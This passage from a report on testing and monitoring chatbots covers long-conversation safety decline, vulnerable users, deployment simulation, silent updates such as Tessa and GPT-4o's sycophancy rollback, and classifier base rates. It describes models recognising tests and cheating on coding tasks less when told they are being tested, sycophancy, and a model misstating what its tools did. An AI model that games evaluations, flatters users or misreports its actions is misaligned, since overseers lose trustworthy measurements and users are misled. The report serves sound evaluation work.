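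Tests can also miss harms because of the subjects they cover. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of how safely models answer adolescents, 51% of replies about offline personal safety received negative scores, compared with 19% of replies about law and public order. An operator who tested mostly legal questions would think the same models much safer than one who tested questions about offline safety, such as meeting strangers.

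Results also depend on the instructions a tester gives the model. Mock and colleagues ran their scenarios with and without a passage that stated the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. The passage reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without the passage. Failures to respond to self-harm also stayed near 75% in the conversations where it came up. These were difficult scenarios, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often real teenagers get bad replies. The homework helper's operator could easily write such a passage, see a large improvement on dependence, and assume that the helper had also become safer for a suicidal pupil.

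### Harms that build up over a conversation

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. A test that ended after the hotline suggestion would miss the later failure.

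*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) suggests two ways that earlier turns in a conversation could weaken safeguards. A model may attend unevenly to a long text, and it tends to accommodate the user's position, so a small concession early makes a larger one more likely later. In the experiments, a simulated user repeatedly pursued the same harmful aim, and a safe first reply did not guarantee safe replies later. The study attributes the decline in safety to this persistence and does not claim that length alone caused it.

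Researchers can measure the effect of conversation history by keeping the latest message the same and varying how much of the earlier conversation the model sees. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with the chat logs of 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave a model a conversation up to one of the user's messages, let it write the next reply, and had another model grade that reply. Most of their tests used up to 20 messages of history. When they added the 350 messages before those, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

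Eighteen people is a small sample, and the researchers selected conversations in which things had already gone wrong. Another model had written the earlier replies, which may have drawn the tested model into a pattern it would not have started itself. But the tests also left out the stored memory and hidden instructions of a real product, which could make a model's behaviour worse. When the researchers gave GPT-4o many of the conversations it had originally taken part in, it showed delusional behaviour in 50% of its replies, compared with 86% in the original logs. Much of that gap would be expected from selecting the worst conversations, but some of it may come from the missing memory and instructions.

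Safeguards can also weaken within a few messages. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 for the first reply to 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. Models specialised for medicine did worse, dropping below 4.0. This should concern operators who chose such a model for a health chatbot because it seemed more careful. Users with no bad intentions can also make a model less reliable. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that when a user kept raising other possible explanations, the model gradually lost confidence in its first answer, even when that answer was right. An anxious patient might do this and come away with a chatbot's support for a mistaken self-diagnosis.

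In the Chinese adolescent benchmark, models that scored well on single messages also tended to score well in conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the ranking changed enough to affect which model an operator would choose. GLM-4-32B came sixth on single messages and first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite dropped from third to eighth. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tested models with simulated children, found that giving a model the user's age could improve its first reply without preventing later replies from getting worse.

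Some harms build up over many replies, none of which a tester would find bad on its own. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes chatbots that gradually give a distressed user too much reassurance or take on a role like a clinician's. Akpinar and colleagues make a similar point about affection. Hundreds of warm replies from a companion chatbot could help a lonely person withdraw from friends, even though any one of them may be harmless. Whether they do depends on circumstances that do not appear in the text.

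Short conversations can also be dangerous. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) modelled its simulated users on documented cases of harm and followed each through the stages of a crisis. It found that 54.8% of the harmful replies came in the first two stages, when users expressed distress only indirectly. Testers need to include short conversations in which nothing yet sounds alarming, as well as very long ones.

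OpenAI has worked on the problem since its statement. In October 2025 it reported that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in a new set of challenging long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which OpenAI published in May, reported a 50% improvement in safe replies for long conversations involving suicide and self-harm. A model that is already over 95% reliable cannot improve by 50%, so either the tests in May were much harder or the model had been doing worse. OpenAI gives only the relative gain, so readers cannot tell how many unsafe replies remained. The company also introduced short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to the next, but it still calls recognizing such gradual risks a difficult, long-term challenge.

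### Users unlike the testers

Most people who test a homework helper are healthy adults who know they are testing it. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, measured how much this might matter. They had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and mania. Each simulated user wanted one of six things from the conversation, such as reassurance, agreement with a harmful belief, or permission to do something risky. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine models, for 810 conversations. A separate model rated how concerning the replies were, from 1 to 10.

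Scores were highest for users with psychosis and mania, and they rose as conversations went on. The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy adults who wanted the same six things, and these users received significantly less concerning replies. A tester who talks to a chatbot as themselves is in effect repeating the test with healthy users.

According to the researchers, qualities most people value in a chatbot, such as warmth and agreement, can strengthen the thoughts that make a vulnerable person ill. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not detect the danger, and could encourage the idea just by asking about it. A tester looking for harmful requests would be unlikely to think of this message, since the user is happy and asks for nothing forbidden.

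Models can avoid these failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 across all the profiles, almost the lowest and therefore best possible score. Its average rose to 1.9 when the researchers replaced the models that played the user and marked the replies. That was still the best result, but the change showed that the score depended partly on which models ran the test. The simulated users also had instructions to provoke failures, so the scores indicate where models are weak, not how often real users encounter those weaknesses.

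Teenagers may also argue with a chatbot in ways that testers don't. Mock and colleagues copied a conversation at the point where a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, then continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as accepting the limit or using emotional pressure to keep asking. Without the safety passage in the instructions, pushing back raised failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points, and did so for more than 80% of the chatbots. When a teenager turned down a suggestion to seek help elsewhere, failures involving emotional dependence rose for more than 90% of the chatbots. Testers who count the first refusal as a success and move on to the next case will miss these failures.

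Simulated users can make up for some of the testers' blind spots, but they are still language models imitating people. Clinicians rated Mock and colleagues' simulated teenagers "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments. Scoring is also uncertain because experts disagree about what a good reply is. Clinicians who rated the same replies for Weilnhammer and colleagues agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, and OpenAI's experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

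### Models that recognise a test

If a model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave differently than it would with users. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three large American suppliers did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have recently come close to American ones at spotting tests.

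Many tests are easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues directly asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it said yes for 98.9% to 100% of those in each group of conventional tests, but for only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for its Claude Sonnet 5 model, a document describing the model's tests, reported that the model often remarked on being tested but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment with a later Anthropic model that found a much larger effect. Given a programming task with a tempting way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only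 7% of the time when a line in the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of its behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how six agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas one might expect models that suspect a test to behave better and so look safer than they are. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was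 incorrect. The models that did worst in tests relative to real use also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

To correct for the effect, a supplier would therefore have to measure its direction and size for each model, rather than assume that every model is a little less safe than its score suggests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has not measured the effect for Claude Mythos 5.2, even though the company found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts.

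Most of this evidence comes from agents and programming tasks. It is less clear how much the problem affects ordinary conversation, where a test can look much like real use. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised their simulated patients as part of an audit, although a model may detect a test without its output showing it.

### Replaying real conversations

The best reply to these criticisms is that testers should use real conversations instead of inventing them. Williams and colleagues developed a method for this called deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations with a released model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. A new OpenAI model that has not yet been released then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and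 other models count the known kinds. The rate of misbehaviour in the simulation is used to forecast the rate after release. After the new model is released, the researchers count again in the same way to check the forecast.

This addresses several problems. The prompts represent real use because users wrote them, including vulnerable users whom no tester would have thought to imitate. Some of the conversations are long. The model also has few clues that it is being tested. Each measured sign of test recognition appeared in simulated conversations at most 2.6 times as often as in real ones.

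The researchers tried the method on four GPT-5 models released between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations. They compared it with the challenging prompts on nine kinds of prohibited content. Across three model changes, the real rate of some kind of content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours that OpenAI tracked, including several kinds of dishonesty, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

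Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts never produced a failure and so could not predict any change. It is fair to count these misses, because a test that shows nothing while the real rate changes several-fold is a bad test. Excluding them would narrow the gap to seven out of ten for the challenging prompts and nine out of ten for the other method. Nine of the 13 cases also come from retrospective analyses. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes only for GPT-5.4, and they revised those forecasts after the model's release.

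Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so a forecast can get a high correlation just by separating common behaviours from rare ones. Forecasting that every rate will stay as it was with the previous model also does this. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was not better on average. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer on 8. Operators most need to know about these changes, but nobody can tell beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

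Some individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very good and others were poor, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

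The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate its use of tools three times as often as its predecessor. It also predicted that misuse of the browser as a calculator would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. That mistake probably hurt few people. The error on emotional reliance is more serious, because the forecast would have led OpenAI to expect a slight improvement, and the rate more than doubled. In a billion replies, about 215,000 more than predicted would encourage an unhealthy attachment.

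The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, particularly in how the model used tools. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause. If so, later forecasts should be more accurate.

Other limits come from the available data. A new product such as the homework helper has no old conversations to replay before its launch, but its operator could use conversations from elsewhere. When the researchers tried this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Such forecasts are still useful, but a general collection probably includes few conversations in which twelve-year-olds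 ask for help with fractions. Even OpenAI's data leave out temporary chats and users who have not agreed to let the company use their conversations to improve its models, and people may well choose those settings for their most sensitive conversations.

The simulation also scores only one reply at a time, and the old model helped write the conversation leading up to it. If a new companion chatbot is slightly more affectionate, its users may confide in it more, return more often and see less of their friends, but no replayed conversation will contain the messages they would then send. In preliminary experiments, the researchers did not find that simulating several more turns meaningfully improved their forecasts. That suggests the limitation matters little for the behaviours they counted, all of which a marker can identify in a single reply, but it is weaker evidence about slow changes in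 the user.

Finally, tests before release can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. New kinds of failure need to be more common to be found, because an audit may overlook something that appears only a few times. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in some 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they could be confident of finding only kinds that occur in about 3 or more of every 100,000 conversations.

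### What tests before release establish well

Tests are very good at finding common failures. If the homework helper writes a whole essay for one in a hundred pupils who ask, 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly expose it, since the chance that none of them does is about 0.004% (0.99<sup>1,000</sup>). A single transcript in which the helper gives a child dangerous advice is also enough to prove that it can do so, however unusual the prompt.

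Tests also show what difference a precaution makes, because the tester can change one thing and keep everything else the same. Tests like those of Mock and colleagues could show an operator that a safety passage reduces emotional dependence but does not help with indirect signs of suicide risk. The operator would then know, before any pupil was in danger, that it needed another precaution for suicide. Nobody could ethically run that experiment on suicidal teenagers. Difficult and invented prompts are valuable for the same reason, and Williams and colleagues recommend keeping them for severe failures that a sample of ordinary conversations would seldom include.

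Forecasts have another use, even when they are wrong. If an operator records before launch that it expects about 10 in 100,000 replies to encourage unhealthy reliance, and then counts 32, it knows that something needs attention.

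## When an approved product changes

A test result applies only to the tested version of a product. The homework helper's operator may test its chatbot for a month before launch, but pupils will soon be using a slightly different version, and perhaps a very different one a year later. OpenAI gave GPT-4o five major updates in its first year as a ChatGPT model, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and each combined many smaller adjustments to its training. Such updates can matter a great deal, as Williams and colleagues' counts of misbehaviour in successive GPT-5 models showed. Approving a product based on tests of its first version therefore means predicting how later versions will behave.

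### What can change, and who finds out

The table lists the main changes that could affect how the homework helper behaves.

| Change | Who makes it | Who would normally know |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The operator, sometimes because the supplier has retired the old one | The operator and the supplier |
| Further training of the same model | The supplier, or the operator with the supplier's tools | Whoever does the training |
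| Edited instructions | The operator | The staff who edit them |
| More stored memory | The operator's software, after each conversation | Usually nobody |
| A new tool, such as web search | The operator | The operator, and Apple if the operator describes it as a new feature |
| An update behind an unchanged model name | The supplier | Possibly only the supplier |
| New users, or old users with new needs | Nobody in particular | The operator, if it looks |

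Apple would learn of very few of these changes. It reviews updates to the app, but the model and the instructions are on servers, where the operator can replace both without changing anything on a pupil's phone. The operator's own launch team would hear about changes that colleagues make on purpose.

A supplier's changes can surprise even the operator. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". A developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 had to ask on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, whether the change also affected the API. An operator can request a model by a fixed version name, but Zhang and Esposito (2026) point out in *Reliability of AI Agents* that a supplier can update what it serves under that name. The operator also cannot keep an old model for ever. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an angry operator who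 had chosen xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in March 2026, only for xAI to retire several models in May with less than two weeks' notice.

Sometimes people begin to use a product differently even though the product stays the same. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

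### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot that led women at risk of an eating disorder through eight short conversations about body image, food and exercise. Its designers wrote all its replies in advance. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe how seven of them read the transcripts at least monthly, covering 52,129 messages from 2,409 users. Some replies were awful. When one user wrote that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, Tessa congratulated her on recognising a moment when she felt confident. The team rewrote such replies, and in the last 26,305 lines of user comments it found only a few minor errors. The reading took at most 60 hours over six months.

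Tessa also had better evidence than most health chatbots have had. It did fairly well in a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), which assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. Those who used Tessa became less worried about their weight and shape. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it was still present after six months. By then, their odds of having avoided an eating disorder were also about twice as high as those of the women on the waiting list.

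In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa for the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), added what it called an enhanced question and answer feature. The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now write new replies. The trial and the months of transcript reading had tested an earlier version that could not do this.

In March 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and expand its use of Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot that May. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a deficit of 500 to 1,000. Many diet websites give the same advice, but it can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa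 down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, replied that the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both may be telling the truth, because NEDA could easily have signed a clause about upgrades without realising that it permitted a different kind of chatbot, and would then have consented to the change without reviewing it.

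There had been warnings. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity sent screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws says this reply came from the script, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the design team, says her team did not write it. Rauws also says that early in 2023 NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that broke its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson says she does not know which incident he means. Since Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft disagree about who wrote the October reply, they probably do not share a record of the product's versions. Without one, NEDA could easily treat each bad answer as an isolated mistake.

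*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that even the original Tessa was not truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to adjust its replies to the user. It cites an exchange in which a user listed reasons for hating herself and Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" But that reply is a typical failure of a fixed script, and Chan and colleagues introduced the algorithm partly to prevent such failures. The algorithm classified each message as positive or negative and selected a prepared reply, so it could choose the wrong reply but could not invent a calorie target. Scripted chatbots remain a realistic option in this field. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with one in everyday use, though only among users who answered a survey.

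### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

NEDA never reviewed Tessa's new version. OpenAI did review its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, with several kinds of test, and released it anyway.

The update changed how OpenAI trained the model. In the last stage of training, a model writes replies to many prompts, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

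The new version generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which tries out each new version by talking to it, said that HH felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the team's impressions.

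OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company edited ChatGPT's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

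OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The A/B test could not make up for the missing test because it partly measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to seek.

Rolling back an update has a similar weakness, because the earlier version may have faults that nobody has measured. OpenAI restored a version from late March and described it as more balanced. It was surely more balanced than HH, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

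OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the episode on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let more users try new versions before release. In the longer one, it said it would change its launch process by adding tests for sycophancy and explicitly approving the model's behaviour at each launch. Problems of personality, reliability or deception could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI would also announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations, which it had not done in April because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

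These changes are sensible, and they amount to a new approval for every release. But experienced testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI does not report how often this happens. If this is common, relying on testers' impressions will lead the company to either delay many good updates or gradually start ignoring its testers again.

### Changes that no release log records

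An operator can also change a chatbot by accident. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI altered some of the code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. xAI said the new code unexpectedly added a set of old instructions, in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI disabled it after the code had been live for 16 hours. xAI traced the behaviour to a few lines. One told Grok to reply "just like a human" and be engaging, which most reviewers would have thought harmless. Another told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Press coverage, including Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), pointed instead to a similar instruction that xAI had added over the weekend and removed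 on Tuesday.

Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart, on matters such as delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. The firm's records show three releases in that period that could have changed Zara's behaviour.

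After correcting for differences between reviewers, the researchers found that Zara's average score had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. The largest jump, 0.34, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent release. Someone may have changed a setting that the records omit, or the supplier may have updated a model without renaming it. The candidates may also have changed, since the share of interviews for software jobs grew from 17% in March to 27% in May. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

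While the average rose, the rate of critical failures, such as losing a candidate's data or dropping the call, went from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Faults in the recordings may account for part of this. Even so, anyone who watched only the average would have missed the increase in critical failures that reviewers recorded.

Zhang and Esposito also estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. In a typical week, Zara's score moved by about 0.086 standard deviations for reasons the release records don't explain. If these movements are independent, they accumulate with the square root of time, so after *h* weeks the uncertainty is about

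0.086 × √*h*

After five weeks this is 0.19, or 0.20 with a little added for error in the last evaluation. That equals the largest change the researchers saw around a release, so by then the firm could no longer rule out that Zara had changed as much as it did in April. But the estimate could be anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks, and nearly all the unexplained movement came from one jump in late May. Five weeks is therefore too uncertain to use as an expiry date, especially for a text chatbot, which has no video to freeze.

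The firm's uncorrected scores hid most of the improvement because a stricter reviewer joined on 21 May. He scored Zara 0.79 standard deviations lower than his colleague did on the same batches. Because he reviewed about half of each batch, his scoring alone would lower the average by about 0.40. Between 9 May and 10 August, the corrected score rose by 0.48, but the uncorrected average rose by only 0.13. If he had later left, the average would have jumped even if Zara had not improved.

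The same thing can happen when a language model marks the conversations, because a new version of the model is in effect a new reviewer. Zhang and Esposito recommend keeping at least one reviewer on every batch and giving part of each batch to two reviewers. An operator that uses an automatic marker can have the old and new versions mark the same conversations before switching.

### Which changes should reopen an approval

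An approver could reopen an approval after any change, after a change in design, or after a change in measured behaviour. Suppose pupils tell the homework helper's operator that the chatbot seems cold, and the operator trains the model further to make it warmer. The purpose, instructions, filters and users stay the same.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models on replies from real conversations, which they had rewritten in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Their scores on standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests hardly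 changed, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, errors rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell, so the extra training alone probably did not cause the increase. A discouraged pupil who writes "I'm rubbish at maths, but I think 0.25 is bigger than 0.3" might get a correction from the original product and a kind but wrong reply from the warmer version.

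A rule that any change reopens the approval would catch the warmer helper, and nobody would have to argue about whether the change was important. But it would require many reviews. Zara's developers made 27 groups of code changes in about five months, and if a full review takes two weeks, reviewing them all would take 54 weeks. Reviewers with such a backlog would soon approve most changes without looking closely. Reviewing only the three releases would be manageable, but it would miss the jump in May. The rule would also delay urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's edit to ChatGPT's instructions on that Sunday night, and it would not help with changes that the approver never hears about.

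A rule about design would reopen the approval when the operator changes the product's purpose, intended users, main features or way of producing replies. It resembles the "substantial modification" rules in some statutes and the change plans that medical device makers can agree with regulators in advance. Most weeks it would require nothing, and it would have covered Tessa's move from written to generated replies. But the operator could reasonably say that a friendlier tone is not a new design, so the extra errors would reach pupils without a review. The approver could count all further training as a change in design, but that would still miss changes to the instructions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that instructing two models to be warmer, without further training,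 also increased errors, though less consistently. A rule that also covered every edit to the instructions would be nearly the same as reviewing any change.

Under a rule about measured behaviour, the operator runs the same tests on the old and new versions and reopens the approval if the results differ by more than a limit set beforehand. The cost depends on how common the behaviour is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two rates whose average is *p*, at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs roughly

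*n* ≈ 16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*<sup>2</sup>

tests of each version. If warmth raises the helper's error rate from 20% to 27%, about 600 questions for each version are enough, which is an afternoon's work for a computer. If it doubles the rate of replies that encourage emotional reliance from 10 to 20 in 100,000, the operator needs about 240,000 replies from each. False alarms add to the cost. With 20 independent behaviours and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, an update that changes nothing still has a 64% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64).

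The rule also depends on having the right tests. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it said that its internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. By then it evidently had the test it had lacked in April. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, describes new tests of emotional reliance and of replies to users with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran these tests on its 15 August version, which it had launched before they existed. That version gave acceptable replies in 51% of the tests on reliance and 27% of those on mental health, compared with 98% and 93% for the 3 October version. The test cases were deliberately difficult and don't represent ordinary traffic, and the results don't establish whether warmth was the cause. Still, they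 show that a version can pass a company's tests for one kind of harm before the company has any test for a closely related one.

Measuring behaviour is still the only one of these rules that can detect a silent update, provided the operator runs the tests on a schedule and not only when it changes something. It makes sense to combine it with the rule about design, since a major redesign can make the old tests irrelevant, as it did with Tessa. Urgent repairs and rollbacks can go live first and be reviewed afterwards. The operator of the warmer homework helper would then need no full review at the outset, but before release it would have to test both versions with the same 600 questions, including many from pupils who are upset and sure of a wrong answer. It should also ask a few teachers to talk to the new version, and delay the release if something seems wrong to them, even if they can't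 say exactly what.

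## Monitoring conversations and users after release

After the homework helper has been in use for a month, its operator might have two million conversations and some complaints from parents. The conversations could show that one pupil is planning suicide and that several have stopped seeing their friends, and they could include a faulty explanation of percentages that no test covered. No single method of monitoring would find all three problems.

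### Checking one message at a time

The quickest method is a safety classifier that scores each message for each kind of risk and flags any score above a threshold. It needs little enough computing power to run on every message and is fast enough to act before the user sees a reply. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human review.

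Such a classifier works best when the danger is explicit in the message itself. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. One user had explained a private code to Ash, in which shapes and symbols meant self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's classifier raised no alarm, although anyone who had read the explanation would have understood the message.

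The operator also has to choose the classifier's threshold. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when its software failed to block content it should have, the classifier had usually underestimated how serious the content was. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but also flag more harmless messages.

A classifier detects only the kinds of problem it was built to detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that while some ChatGPT users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material. They were not yet searching for psychological distress, so the company did not see how widespread these conversations were. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a broader search, in which AI judges review millions of conversations for anything that seems to have gone wrong for the user. Some of the problems the judges flagged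 appeared to be imperceptible to people, which could make the method very valuable but also makes those findings hard to confirm.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a product has a million users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, show signs of suicidal planning. A classifier catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

True alarms: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

False alarms: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

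Share of alarms that are right: 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

The classifier is right about 99% of users, and yet nearly nine in ten of its alarms are false. Statisticians call the share of alarms that are right the precision, and the share of real cases that the classifier catches the recall. If *p* is the prevalence, *c* the recall and *f* the share of other users wrongly flagged, then

precision = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

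When *p* is this small, precision depends mostly on the false-flag rate, *f*. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 12% to 13%, whereas cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 57%.

Reviewing the 11,335 alarms at five minutes each would take about 945 hours, or a week's work for 24 people. At the same rates, a product with 1.2 billion weekly users, such as ChatGPT, would require more than 28,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's actual team is evidently far smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

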